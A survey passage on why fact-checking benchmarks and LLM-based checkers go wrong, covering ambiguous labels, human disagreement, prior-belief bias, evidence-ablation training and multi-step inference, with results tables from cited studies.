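Seo and colleagues found that 276 claims, 16% of the total, were ambiguous or mislabelled, but they warn against treating this as an error rate for the original benchmarks. Before the audit, they had a model read each claim without its document and discard any that seemed too vague to check, such as "The band will be inducted anyway", which does not identify the band. This removed about 42% of the claims. Some of the discarded claims would be clear next to their documents, but the unfiltered benchmarks may well contain more ambiguity than the audit found.

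Ambiguity was most common in ExpertQA (14% of the sampled claims), TofuEval-MediaS (13%) and AggreFact-CNN (13%). These three datasets also have the lowest scores on the LLM-AggreFact leaderboard. This overlap is partly a result of the method, because people inspected more claims where there was more disagreement with the labels. Still, the readers changed at least 7 of the 50 "unsupported" labels in the ExpertQA sample to "supported", which strengthens the suspicion that scores on ExpertQA have stalled partly because of its labels.

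### Four kinds of ambiguity

Seo and colleagues sorted the ambiguous claims by the main source of doubt. About 2.5% fitted none of the four kinds.

| Kind | Share | What the passage contains | What is claimed | The doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual | 37.7% | An account of a fashion photographer called Richardson | Terry Richardson is a famous fashion photographer | The passage never gives a first name |
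| Linguistic | 29.6% | A betting company deleted a tweet, called it a joke and said it meant no offence | The company apologised | Whether that amounts to an apology |
| Knowledge | 20.1% | A table of a language's consonants that includes the phonetic symbol ɲ | The language uses the Spanish ñ | Whether the reader knows that the two match |
| Numerical | 10.1% | American men weigh 197.9 pounds on average | They weigh around 198 pounds | Whether rounding is acceptable |

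Some of these cases are much more debatable than others. Few readers would deny that 197.9 is "around 198", but a claim counted as ambiguous if either of the two researchers saw something debatable in it. A written rule about rounding or background knowledge would settle many of the numerical and knowledge cases. Rules help less with the apology, because people use the word differently.

### Readers who stay divided

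Some disagreement among annotators seems to reflect real differences in judgment rather than carelessness, so collecting more labels would not average it away. In *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019) had about 50 people rate each of 496 pairs of sentences on a slider from "definitely not true" to "definitely true". An average of 39 ratings per pair survived quality checks. If the ratings were noise around one right answer, they should form a single peak. For each pair, the researchers fitted one model with a single peak and another that allowed several, then checked which better predicted ten held-back ratings. One peak was enough for most pairs, but for many others several peaks predicted better because the held-back ratings were split too.

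In *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) introduced ChaosNLI, a dataset that includes 100 new labels for each of 3,113 SNLI and MultiNLI pairs on which only three of the five original annotators had agreed. They blocked workers who did badly on pairs with an obvious answer. The new majority label differed from the old one on 25% of the SNLI pairs and 32% of the MultiNLI pairs. Because they had picked contested pairs, the changed labels make up only 4–5% of the full development sets.

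The table shows how the 100 votes fell on five of these pairs, with some passages shortened.

| Passage | Claim | Supported | Not addressed | Contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person is gliding with a huge parachute | The person is falling to safety with the parachute | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| A woman on a bench is wearing headphones | A woman is listening to music | 7 | 93 | 0 |
| You could annex Cuba, but they wouldn't like that a bit | Annexing Cuba is a great idea | 0 | 31 | 69 |
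| Sorry but that's how it is | This is how things are and there are no apologies about it | 48 | 12 | 40 |
| Tourist Information offices can be very helpful | Some Tourist Information offices are very unhelpful | 25 | 49 | 26 |

Merging the last two columns into "unsupported", as most fact-checking benchmarks do, removes the dispute about Cuba, since nobody thought the passage supported the claim. For the "sorry" pair, "supported" has the most votes (48) when there are three labels but loses 48 to 52 when there are two. The parachute pair remains tied. ChaosNLI therefore overstates how often people would disagree about a two-way verdict, though some of the disagreement is about whether the passage supports the claim.

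To see whether these splits were stable, Nie and colleagues recruited another 100 people for a sample of the pairs. They compared the two groups using the Jensen–Shannon distance. For two sets of proportions p and q whose average is m, it is

√(½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m)), where KL(p‖m) = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/mᵢ).

The distance is 0 when the proportions are identical and at most 1. The two groups of people were only 0.06 apart on SNLI and 0.07 apart on MultiNLI. On MultiNLI, the second group's majority label matched the first group's for 86% of the pairs but matched the original label, which came from five annotators, for only 66%, so five annotators are too few to settle a contested pair.

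A stable split among annotators can still include mistaken labels. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) had four annotators label 500 of the MultiNLI pairs and explain each label. At least a month later, the same four judged all the explanations, including their own, without seeing who had written them. They approved 88.6% of their own explanations. But they had given the pairs 878 labels, counting each label once per pair, and for 129 of these, nobody who had chosen the label still supported it.

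One of the affected pairs is about advertising inserts in newspapers. The passage says they might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents each, and the claim is that they can cost as much as $5. The annotators initially used all three labels. After reconsidering, they kept only "not addressed", because a minimum price doesn't determine the maximum. The annotator who had chosen "contradicted" withdrew that label, although two colleagues had found the explanation for it reasonable.

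Removing labels that annotators had assigned and then rejected themselves raised agreement from 0.35 to 0.50 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Keeping only the labels that most of the other annotators accepted raised it to 0.69. Some increase was inevitable, since the procedure removes labels that people objected to. But pairs still had 1.28 acceptable labels on average after the stricter test, so some had more than one defensible answer.

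Much of the remaining disagreement seems to depend on the annotator. Chew, Eckman and colleagues reanalysed the same data in *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026). They found that annotators differed in how readily they accepted explanations, by about as much as the pairs differed in how acceptable their explanations were. Some annotators also consistently accepted each other's reasoning. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) adds that the four annotators used the three labels in different proportions. Four people are too few to show how much readers in general vary, but if some people are consistently stricter than others, that would fit the pattern in GrayFacts.

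The wording of a claim is a weak predictor of disagreement. Choi (2026), in *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?*, tagged the ChaosNLI pairs for negation, quantifiers such as "most" and "every", and related features. Together, these features explained only a few percent of the variation in how much people disagreed. They might explain more in ordinary data, because ChaosNLI contains only contested pairs. Readers split three ways on the claim about unhelpful tourist offices, although it has none of the words Choi expected to cause disagreement.

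### Model probabilities and human opinion

When a model gives "supported" a probability of 60%, the number might reflect the model's own uncertainty, or it might reflect that about 60% of readers would say "supported". These differ when readers disagree about whether a passage supports a claim. For example, a model could predict with certainty that exactly half of all readers will accept the parachute claim.

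The models that Nie and colleagues tested in 2020 reflected the human split poorly. On MultiNLI, their distance from human opinion was about 0.31, no better than giving each label a probability of one third. Madaan and colleagues repeated the comparison with their six base models in 2024. All six came closer to the human proportions than chance or the older models did, and the larger models came closer than the smaller ones. The distance shrank steadily during training but remained far greater than the distance between two groups of people.

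Models were more accurate where people agreed more on the answer. The largest, Llama 3.1 405B, was nearly always right where people agreed and did much worse where they did not. On the MultiNLI pairs in ChaosNLI, its accuracy was 64.0% against the original labels and 69.7% against the majority vote of 100 annotators, so more than five points of its apparent error came from the choice of labels.

This progress may not continue with newer training methods. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) found that models trained on questions with checkable answers predicted the spread of human labels less well than models trained on human preferences, especially where people disagreed most. Rewarding a model for reaching one correct answer plausibly teaches it to commit to a single answer. A decision model's probabilities are therefore not a safe forecast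 of how readers would vote unless someone has tested them against human votes.

### Additions that readers may not mind

Readers can also agree that a statement goes beyond the passage and disagree about whether that is a fault. Bao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *FaithBench*, collected 660 summaries of short passages by ten models and had annotators, most of them specialists, mark every doubtful stretch of text. Besides "unwanted" additions, which contradict the passage or have no basis in it or in fact, they used two intermediate labels:

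- **Questionable:** people may disagree about whether this is an unsupported addition at all.
- **Benign:** the passage clearly doesn't support it, but general knowledge, common sense or logic does, and a reader would accept or welcome it.

Even specialists found these distinctions hard to make. When annotators worked alone in the first round, their agreement was sometimes as low as zero on Krippendorff's alpha. After discussion, it reached 0.75 for summaries that were either clean or clearly faulty, but only 0.58 when "questionable" was a separate label.

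The ranking of summarising models depends on which additions count as errors. Claude 3.5 Sonnet often added things that were true. It ranked fourth of ten when only unwanted additions counted, with 49% of its summaries at fault. Counting questionable and benign additions too raised that figure to 84% and dropped the model to a tie for seventh.

The best checker reached a balanced accuracy of only 58% on FaithBench. This score is weak evidence of how checkers perform in ordinary use, because Bao and colleagues deliberately chose passages whose summaries had divided existing checkers. They also counted benign additions as acceptable, so a checker lost marks for flagging one, even though "unsupported" is the right verdict when the question is entailment. Whether an addition does harm should be judged separately from whether the passage supports it.

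### One label or a spread of readings

Many researchers keep one label per claim and try to make the labels cleaner, as Seo and colleagues did. A single label suits an editor, who has to decide whether to print a sentence, and readers agree about most sentences. Some disagreements are mistakes that people correct when they look again. Clearer rules can remove others. Soon after the first PASCAL contest, Zaenen and colleagues argued that the task should specify how much world knowledge a reader may use.

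Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, and Nie and colleagues, would instead score models against the whole distribution of human answers. They side with Christopher Manning, who replied to Zaenen in 2006 that the task should capture the inferences people naturally make. Nie and colleagues add that matching the majority on the most contested pairs is close to guessing, so a higher score there may not mean a better model. Chew and colleagues argue that one label is defensible when disagreement comes mainly from hard items, but that a distribution is better when it comes from lasting differences between annotators.

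A distribution of labels depends on who provides them, and chemists would label "ferrous sulfate heptahydrate" differently from the public. It includes mistakes as well as valid readings unless someone removes the mistakes, and collecting 100 labels per claim is expensive. It also doesn't show why annotators disagree, so *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) argues for detecting ambiguity directly.

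For fact-checking, a single label is the better default, provided that the benchmark states how strict it is and marks contested claims instead of forcing a verdict on them. Checkers should do the same. If an editor knows that "apologised" is the problem in "the company apologised", the editor can write instead that the company called the tweet a joke and said it meant no offence. The editor gains little from learning that 55% of readers would accept the original wording.

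## Judging a claim by prior belief instead of the passage

A language model may accept a claim because it matches what the model learned in training, even if the passage doesn't support it. For example, if the passage is "Marie Curie moved to Paris in 1891" and the claim is "Marie Curie won two Nobel Prizes", the claim is true but the passage doesn't support it. A model may also reject a claim that the passage plainly supports because the claim conflicts with its training.

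### The random-premise test

McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, named the first error *attestation bias*, because the model favours claims that its training text probably attests. They tested GPT-3.5, LLaMA-65B and PaLM-540B on Levy/Holt, a dataset of short statements in which a single phrase links two things. They used pairs where any entailment runs only one way. "Geysers are common to New Zealand" entails "Geysers are found in New Zealand", for example, but not the reverse. The test works as follows:

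1. Ask the model, without any passage, whether the claim is true, false or unknown. If it answers "true", the claim counts as attested.
2. Keep the claim and the names, but replace the linking phrase in the passage with a random one that fits the same kinds of things. For the claim "George Bush is a politician from Texas", the passage "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" becomes "George Bush resided in Texas".
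3. Show the model four worked examples and ask whether the new passage entails the claim. The right answer is now almost always no.
4. Compare how often the model wrongly answers yes for attested claims and for the rest.

A checker that relied only on the passage should do about equally well on attested claims and the others. GPT-3.5 wrongly answered yes for 41.3% of the attested claims, 2.2 times the rate for the others (18.8%). The ratio was 1.9 for LLaMA and 2.0 for PaLM. McKenna and colleagues inspected the random pairs by hand and found that 9.6% of the new passages happened to entail the claim. Those pairs could explain most of GPT-3.5's gap only if nearly all of them involved attested claims.

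Another experiment changed the names in each passage and claim without changing whether the passage supported the claim. For example, "India exports tons of rice" entails "India exports rice", and the entailment still holds if Helsinki replaces India and Granny Smith apples replace rice. GPT-3.5 correctly identified 92.3% of supported claims with the original names, 66.5% with random obscure names, and only 55.3% with random famous ones. The model seems to have relied on information about the names from its training, and having more of that information made it worse at drawing new inferences about them.

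Prompting GPT-3.5 to ignore whether the statements were true barely helped. Its error rates in the random-premise test fell only to 39.0% and 17.6%. LLaMA and PaLM had been trained only to predict text, so the bias must arise during that stage and not during later training to follow instructions.

To measure how much prior belief hurts performance, McKenna and colleagues split the original pairs by whether the model's belief about the claim matched the right answer. The two conflict for the passage "Apple bought Samsung" and the claim "Apple owns Samsung", because the claim is false but the passage entails it. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, GPT-3.5 scored 85.0 when its belief matched the right answer and 10.8 when it conflicted.

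The effect was smaller on the longer, more varied sentences of the first PASCAL contest, where GPT-3.5 scored 84.6 and 47.5, and PaLM scored 87.1 and 83.4. Results on Levy/Holt probably overstate the problem for ordinary passages, because its bare statements give a model little information besides the names.

### An attempt to exploit the bias

In *Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2024) tried to make use of attestation bias. If a passage is true, everything it entails is also true. So when a model already judges the passage true, whether it also judges the claim true is a useful clue to whether the passage entails the claim.

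Their method therefore replaces the passage with similar statements that the model believes. For "Apple bought Samsung", the model first identifies both names as companies. It then writes roughly ten statements of the same form, such as "Google bought YouTube", and judges whether each one entails the matching claim, such as "Google owns YouTube". The method averages these judgements to decide whether "Apple bought Samsung" entails "Apple owns Samsung".

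On the same kind of scale, the method raised Llama 3 70B's score on Levy/Holt from 36.7 to 50.9 and GPT-3.5's from 23.9 to 35.5. Llama 3's score rose from 0 to 23.8 on examples where prior belief favored the wrong answer, but fell from 81.1 to 69.6 where prior belief had helped, leaving a gap of about 46 points between the two groups.

The method needs about ten extra queries per judgement, and its logic is unreliable. Most well-known subsidiaries were bought by their owners, so a list of familiar examples could make "owns" appear to entail "bought". Liu and colleagues also found that the method worsened a second bias reported in the 2023 work, a tendency to accept a claim whose wording is more common than the passage's. The method would also be hard to apply to a real paragraph, which has no single phrase to reuse with new names.

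### What happens when the evidence disappears

A more direct test is to remove the evidence and see whether the verdict changes. In *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave models a claim and a numbered list of sentences, and asked them for a verdict and the sentences it was based on. They then deleted the cited sentences and asked again, for four rounds.

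Every claim in the test was originally supported or contradicted. Once the evidence is gone, the model should switch to "not enough information", so its accuracy against the original label should fall to zero. Deng and colleagues measure the first drop as

immediate sensitivity = 1 − a₁/a₀,

where a₀ is the accuracy before any deletion and a₁ is the accuracy after the first round. A perfectly evidence-bound checker would score 100%. The table gives results on FEVER, a large set of claims about Wikipedia articles.

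| Model | Initial accuracy (%) | Share of accuracy lost after one round (%) | Share lost after four rounds (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 80.8 | 75.2 | 98.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 83.2 | 67.0 | 95.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 87.2 | 54.9 | 78.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.1 | 43.8 | 67.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary fine-tuning | 96.2 | 10.8 | 11.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained with REAL | 95.7 | 99.1 | 100.0 |

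After the first deletion, Llama 3.1 8B still gave the original verdict on about 47% of the claims. In one case, it still concluded that Queen is a British rock band formed in London, citing a sentence that didn't show this.

A model is sometimes right to keep its answer after a supporting sentence is deleted, because another sentence may support the claim just as well. This probably explains much of Gemini's behaviour, since its accuracy fell almost to zero as more sentences were deleted. It explains GPT-4o-mini's behaviour less convincingly, because that model kept over a fifth of its accuracy after four rounds of deletion.

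Ordinary fine-tuning made the model more accurate but far less sensitive to the evidence. Deng and colleagues attribute the insensitivity to memory, but there may also be a simpler cause. They left out claims originally labelled "not enough information", so the model wasn't trained to give that answer and may have almost stopped giving it. That can't be the full explanation, because the model still had to choose between "supported" and "contradicted", and it was right about 86% of the time after its cited evidence was removed. It must have drawn on memory, remaining evidence or clues in the claim's wording.

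REAL, short for Rigorous Evidence Ablation Learning, is the remedy that Deng and colleagues propose. Each training claim appears twice:

- With the full set of sentences, the target is the correct verdict and the sentences that justify it.
- With those sentences removed, the target is "not enough information" and no citations.

The training loss is the sum of the two errors, −log P(verdict, evidence | full text) − log P("not enough information", no evidence | reduced text). The claim is the same for the full and reduced texts, so a model can't do well on both by using memorized information about whether the claim is true.

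This works only if the removal is thorough. FEVER's annotators marked enough sentences to settle each claim, but not always every relevant one. If a supporting sentence stayed in the reduced text, training would teach the model to ignore good evidence. Deng and colleagues therefore used three other models to search for further evidence, and added the sentences that most of them picked to the marked evidence.

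The trained behaviour carried over to scientific, climate and COVID-19 claims, where the first deletion removed 92–96% of the accuracy. REAL had little effect on initial accuracy compared with ordinary fine-tuning, except on the climate claims, where accuracy was 74.9% instead of 84.5%. The climate evidence consists of isolated sentences from several articles, which may cause a checker trained to withhold judgement to do so too often. REAL seems worthwhile despite this lower accuracy for anyone who needs the cited source to support the claim. The models in this comparison are small or date from 2024 and 2025, so leading models may need the training less.

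### Belief bias in syllogisms

Syllogisms give a cleaner test because logic alone determines the right answer. A syllogism draws a conclusion from two premises and is valid if the premises entail the conclusion. Psychologists have known for decades that people tend to accept invalid syllogisms with believable conclusions and reject valid ones with unbelievable conclusions. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh, 2026) gives an example of each.

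An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are true, even if the conclusion is unbelievable. For example, "whales walk" follows from "all mammals walk" and "whales are mammals." The conclusion is false in the real world only because the first premise is false.

An invalid argument can have a believable conclusion, as in "All flowers need water. Roses need water. Therefore roses are flowers." All three sentences are true, but the conclusion doesn't follow from the premises, because things other than flowers can need water too. If "roses" is replaced with "dogs", the premises are still true but the conclusion is false.

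Poddar and colleagues gave 160 such arguments to 14 models. Twelve models were more accurate when logic and belief agreed than when they conflicted, and the gap averaged 10.8 points across all 14. It was 0.9 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 28 for Qwen3-Next 80B Thinking.

Those gaps overstate the effect of belief because the two sets of arguments also differ in vocabulary. Half of the 160 arguments use nonsense words such as "blargs", and the study counts their conclusions as unbelievable.

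| | Valid | Invalid |
|---|---|---|
| Logic matches belief | 18 | 64 |
| Logic clashes with belief | 58 | 20 |

A model that rejected every argument would get 78% of the first row right and 26% of the second, a 52-point gap that has nothing to do with belief. A model that ignored belief would show a gap of about 0.52 × (share of invalid arguments rejected − share of valid arguments accepted). Qwen3-Next Thinking rejected nearly all the invalid arguments but accepted only 42.8% of the valid ones, which predicts a gap of about 30 points. Its actual gap of 28 is therefore no evidence of belief bias. The same calculation for all 14 models accounts for about seven of the 10.8 points, leaving about four for belief. The nonsense arguments may also dilute the effect, because there are no prior beliefs about made-up things such as "blargs".

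Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-OSS-20B each judged over 99% of the arguments correctly, so prior belief can't have caused many errors on syllogisms this simple.

### How models represent validity and plausibility

Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, avoid the problem of unequal groups by comparing valid arguments only with valid ones and invalid only with invalid. Their *content effect* is the average of two differences in accuracy: how much better a model does on valid arguments when the conclusion is plausible, and how much better it does on invalid arguments when the conclusion is implausible. They built 1,280 syllogisms from sets of terms such as labradors, dogs and canines. These are the results for Qwen2.5-32B:

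| Argument | Correct without reasoning (%) | Correct with step-by-step reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Valid, plausible conclusion | 100.0 | 98.7 |
| Valid, implausible conclusion | 60.9 | 93.1 |
| Invalid, plausible conclusion | 67.5 | 86.6 |
| Invalid, implausible conclusion | 98.0 | 100.0 |

Reasoning cut the content effect from about 35 points to under 10. For Qwen3-14B, a newer model trained to reason at length, the effect fell from 21 points to under 2.

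Bertolazzi and colleagues then examined the models' activations, the long lists of numbers that represent the input at each layer. They averaged the activations for arguments that the model judged valid and subtracted the average for those it judged invalid. The difference is a direction that represents validity. They found a direction for plausibility in the same way, using single statements that the model judged true or false.

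The directions for validity and plausibility had a cosine similarity of roughly 0.5 to 0.6 in the two main models (1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones). The validity direction was much less similar to those for two control concepts, harmlessness and whether one category contains another. Models with more similar validity and plausibility directions also tended to show larger content effects.

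A correlation like this could have some other cause, so the researchers added or subtracted the plausibility direction in some of the later layers. This often flipped a model's judgment of validity. Adding or subtracting the validity direction could likewise change its judgment of whether a statement was true. This is good evidence that the models partly use the same internal signal to judge whether a statement is true and whether a conclusion follows.

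If this bias arises because a model's signals for truth and validity overlap, separating them should reduce it. Bertolazzi and colleagues subtracted the average activations during truth judgements from those during validity judgements, scaled up the difference, and added it to the model's activations while it assessed arguments. Qwen2.5-32B's content effect, which measures this bias, fell from 35 points to 7. Its accuracy rose only from 81.6% to 82.2%, so it made nearly as many mistakes as before, but they depended less on whether the conclusion was believable.

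The analysis doesn't explain why the bias was much smaller when models reasoned step by step, since the two directions were about as similar as when they didn't. It also doesn't establish why the directions are similar. Bertolazzi and colleagues conjecture that valid arguments in training text usually have true premises, so models are rarely trained on valid arguments for false conclusions.

### SemEval-2026 Task 11

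A 2026 task at SemEval, a series of language-processing contests, tested whether systems could judge an argument's logic separately from its content. One of its believable but invalid arguments runs, in plainer words: not all canines are fish, and no fish are mammals, so every canine is a mammal. Systems had to judge such arguments in English and then in 12 languages, including Swahili, Bengali and Telugu. All the training data was in English. Two of the four subtasks added irrelevant premises and required systems to identify the relevant ones.

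For the basic subtask, the score is

accuracy / (1 + ln(1 + content effect)),

with both quantities in percentage points. The logarithm makes the first point of content effect by far the most expensive. A system with 95% accuracy scores 95 if its content effect is 0, 56 if it is 1 and 40 if it is 3.

The contest's measure of the content effect is also broader than the one Bertolazzi and colleagues use. Half of it is the difference in accuracy between plausible and implausible arguments of the same validity. The other half is the difference between valid and invalid arguments of the same plausibility, which reflects any general tendency to answer "valid" or "invalid".

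*FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (Akinfaderin and Diallo, 2026) includes a set-up that translated each argument into symbols and passed it to a theorem prover that had no access to the content. Translation errors made this set-up reject about half the valid arguments, which gave it a content effect of 26. Yet its accuracy differed by only one to three points between believable and unbelievable arguments of the same validity.

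Their main system took a majority vote among five combinations of open model and prompt, and used the prover to settle votes of three to two. In cross-validation on the 960 arguments, it reached 94.3% accuracy with a content effect of 2.85, for an average score of 41.88. A system that got exactly half of each group right would score 50, so the score means little without the accuracy. Whether a conclusion was believable made very little difference to the five-way vote before the prover was used. The vote was 96% accurate on valid arguments with either kind of conclusion. On invalid ones, it was 90.2% accurate when the conclusion was believable and 91.9% when it wasn't.

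Other entrants also tried to remove the content of each argument before judging it. *ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) reports that reducing each argument to its logical form substantially lowered the content effect while keeping accuracy high.

### Newer models and the effect of thinking

Textbook syllogisms may no longer be hard enough to reveal the bias in the best models. Revising a conclusion as evidence arrives is harder, and *DERELAB* (2026) tests whether models do so even when the new evidence conflicts with their prior beliefs. Most models, including GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini, showed a significant bias towards those beliefs. When new evidence weakened a conclusion, GPT-5-mini recognised this about 95% of the time, but it gave the right verdict on entailment only about 20% of the time. The bias was much weaker for both GPT models on a simpler kind of update, and thinking suppressed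 it in Qwen3-32B.

*Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks* (2026) found a similar benefit from reasoning. It gave models an ordering, such as US states by population, that either matched the real one or reversed it. Without reasoning, models were more accurate when the ordering matched. Accuracy on the reversed orderings recovered as the models reasoned, and Qwen3-32B needed more reasoning for items further apart in the order.

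The leading models of late 2026 are not among those tested, and they are probably less prone to the bias, at least when they think before answering. The results are more worrying for decision models, which answer in one pass. Some of these are trained to reproduce the verdicts that a model reaches after thinking, which may give them some of the same protection. A developer should still test a decision model on claims that contradict common knowledge before relying on it.

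### When prior belief helps

Textual entailment assumes a reader with ordinary background knowledge, so a checker needs some prior beliefs. If a passage reports that a conference took place in Lyon, a checker has to know that Lyon is in France to accept that the conference took place in France. The checker still relies on the passage, because the claim would have no support without the sentence about Lyon. In the Marie Curie example, the checker uses its knowledge in place of the passage and would give the same answer if the passage were deleted. How much background a checker may assume is sometimes debatable, as with the phonetic symbol for the Spanish ñ, but that debate is still about whether the passage supports the claim.

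Prior belief does the most harm when a source differs from what is usual or well known. If a newspaper reports that a minister resigned after the model's training ended, a checker that relies on its training may reject an accurate summary of the report. McKenna and colleagues give the example of a staff rulebook. If a company's rule on sick leave differs from common practice, a checker may accept an answer that describes common practice instead of the rule.

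The bias is also a particular problem when one language model checks another's work. Models train on much of the same text, so they are likely to share some misconceptions. If the model writing a summary adds a popular myth that isn't in the source, the model checking it may accept the myth because it learned the same one.

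## Logical form and chains of inference

A checker that ignores its prior beliefs can still get the logic wrong. It can misread the logical form of a sentence, for instance by taking "only if" to mean "if". It can read a sentence correctly but misapply it, for instance by concluding from "every judge is a lawyer" that a particular lawyer is a judge. Or it can make each inference correctly on its own but fail to chain several together. These errors need different remedies. A theorem prover, for example, never misapplies a rule, but it can't detect that the rule came from a misread sentence.

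### A claim that takes three steps

Consider another invented passage:

> The Harbour Museum has requested a grant of €80,000. Requests above €50,000 go to the full board, and smaller ones go to a committee. Every request to the full board must include an audited budget. A budget counts as audited only if a chartered accountant has signed it.

The claim is that the museum's request must include a budget signed by a chartered accountant. No single sentence states this, but the passage entails it:

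1. €80,000 is more than €50,000, so the museum's request goes to the full board.
2. Every request to the full board must include an audited budget, so the museum's request must include one.
3. A budget without a chartered accountant's signature doesn't count as audited, so the museum's budget must have that signature.

Other claims about the same passage help to locate an error. "Any budget signed by a chartered accountant counts as audited" is unsupported, because there may be further requirements. A checker that accepts it has probably misread "only if". "Any request with an audited budget goes to the full board" is also unsupported, because a small request could include an audited budget. A checker that accepts this claim has reversed a rule. A checker that accepts each of the three steps separately but rejects the final claim has failed to chain them together.

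Deleting the sentence about requests to the full board removes the support for the claim but leaves nearly all of the claim's words in the passage, so a checker that mostly matches words will miss the loss of support.

Errors can also accumulate along a chain. If a checker gets each step right with probability p, and its errors are independent, it gets all k steps right with probability pᵏ. At 95% per step, that is 86% for three steps and 60% for ten. Real accuracy may be higher or lower, partly because a checker that makes a mistake midway can still pick the right one of the two verdicts by luck.

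### Small checkers on HoVer and CoverBench

Two fact-checking datasets test this kind of inference. HoVer's claims combine facts from several Wikipedia articles. CoverBench collects complex claims from nine earlier datasets, including claims about financial tables and structured data. Seo and colleagues compared checkers on both datasets, using labels they had cleaned, and scored them by macro F1.

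| Checker | LLM-AggreFact datasets | SciFact | HoVer | CoverBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 85.4 | 93.2 | 85.3 | 75.1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 83.7 | 89.8 | 81.6 | 74.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.0 | 93.2 | 79.0 | 71.3 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 79.3 | 92.2 | 78.3 | 68.5 |
| MiniCheck 7B | 82.0 | 89.8 | 74.9 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained on ANLI | 80.8 | 86.5 | 75.6 | 58.5 |
| ClearCheck (the same, plus multi-step data) | 81.1 | 87.5 | 81.0 | 66.0 |

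MiniCheck 7B is only 3.4 points behind o1 on the LLM-AggreFact datasets, but 10.4 points behind on HoVer and 15.8 behind on CoverBench. Chaining probably explains only part of these larger gaps, because the four general models had nine worked examples in their prompts, some of them multi-step, and MiniCheck had none. CoverBench also requires a checker to read tables, so HoVer is the cleaner test of chaining.

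Seo and colleagues tried to close the gap by training ClearCheck with synthetic data. To make each example, a large model extracts a fact from a Wikipedia article, asks a question about it, and answers the question from another article. For instance, it might take "Computers can execute programs" from an article on computers, ask what a computer program is, and find the answer in the article on programs. After several rounds, the model writes a claim that depends on all the facts. To make a claim unsupported, the procedure either removes some of the articles or changes a detail in the claim.

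Adding 25,200 of these examples to 57,000 from ANLI raised the score by 5.4 points on HoVer and 7.5 on CoverBench, but barely changed it on the LLM-AggreFact datasets. The size of the gains is uncertain because the cleaned sets contain only 281 HoVer claims and 238 CoverBench claims, so each score could be off by about five or six points. Still, HoVer and CoverBench are where one would expect gains. ClearCheck nearly matches Llama 3.1 405B on HoVer, although Llama is about 50 times larger and generated ClearCheck's training data.

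Larger models have had trouble with chains of inference too. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) surveys studies in which models knew two facts but failed to combine them. Performance fell further as the number of facts grew or as researchers added irrelevant ones, and models had similar trouble with claims made up of several facts. They did better when they thought before answering. Most of the studies tested models from 2025 or earlier, so they are a poor guide to the leading models of late 2026.

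A more recent test, *LogiConBench* (Chen et al., 2026), generates networks of logically related propositions, works out which combinations of labels are consistent, and puts the propositions into ordinary language. On the hardest of its three tasks, called Enumerative, the best of 14 frontier models gave an exactly correct answer only 34% of the time. This task appears to require listing every consistent combination. That is much harder than judging one claim, because ten propositions can be true or false in 1,024 combinations, and leaving out a single consistent one makes the answer wrong. The result shows that frontier models can fail on large logical problems, but not that they often fail on claims that require three steps of inference.

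### Reversing the direction of inference

Entailment usually holds in only one direction. For example, "a cyclist in a red jacket" entails "a cyclist", but not the reverse. Contradiction holds in both directions, because if a passage rules out a claim, the claim also rules out the passage. A researcher can therefore swap the passage and the claim and check whether a model's two verdicts are consistent. If the model finds a contradiction in one direction and support in the other, the researcher can tell without a human label that at least one verdict is wrong.

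Larraya, Altuna and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Logical Coherence of LLMs via Fine-Grained NLI*, ran tests of this kind on pairs of phrases with small differences in meaning. The tests covered the three main types of transformer, the design behind nearly all language models. The models' verdicts were often inconsistent when the direction changed, and many of the errors involved the semantic relation between the phrases. Larraya and colleagues measured consistency separately from accuracy, which matters because two verdicts can be compatible and both wrong.

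*CausalSim* makes a similar comparison between "A implies B" and "B implies A". All six models it tested showed systematic differences between the two directions, and high accuracy in the forward direction didn't guarantee consistency. Prior belief could explain some of these differences. "If it rains, the ground gets wet" is more familiar than its reverse, so a model may do well on the forward version without following its logic.

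Larraya and colleagues conclude that current transformer architectures lack this kind of coherence, which goes further than their evidence because a model's failure may be due to its training instead. Short phrases also leave out the context a real passage provides. But the error they found matters for fact-checking, where overstated claims often reverse the entailment. For example, a claim about "older adults" doesn't follow from a result about "older adults who live alone", even though the wording is similar.

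Swapping the direction of inference can change the correct verdict, unlike the change of prompt order that Panahi and colleagues tested in Farsi. The "reversal curse" in the survey by Song and colleagues is a separate failure of memory, where a model trained on "A is B" fails to recall that B is A. It has little direct bearing on entailment, because a checker is given the sentence and doesn't have to recall it.

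### What a single pass can compute

There is also a theoretical reason to expect trouble with long chains. A transformer passes its input through a fixed number of layers. Each layer can combine information from many words at once, but its results are available only to later layers. The number of layers therefore limits how many dependent steps the model can perform before it produces its next word, however long the input is. A decision model gives its verdict at that point, while a model that thinks can write down an intermediate result, read it back and continue.

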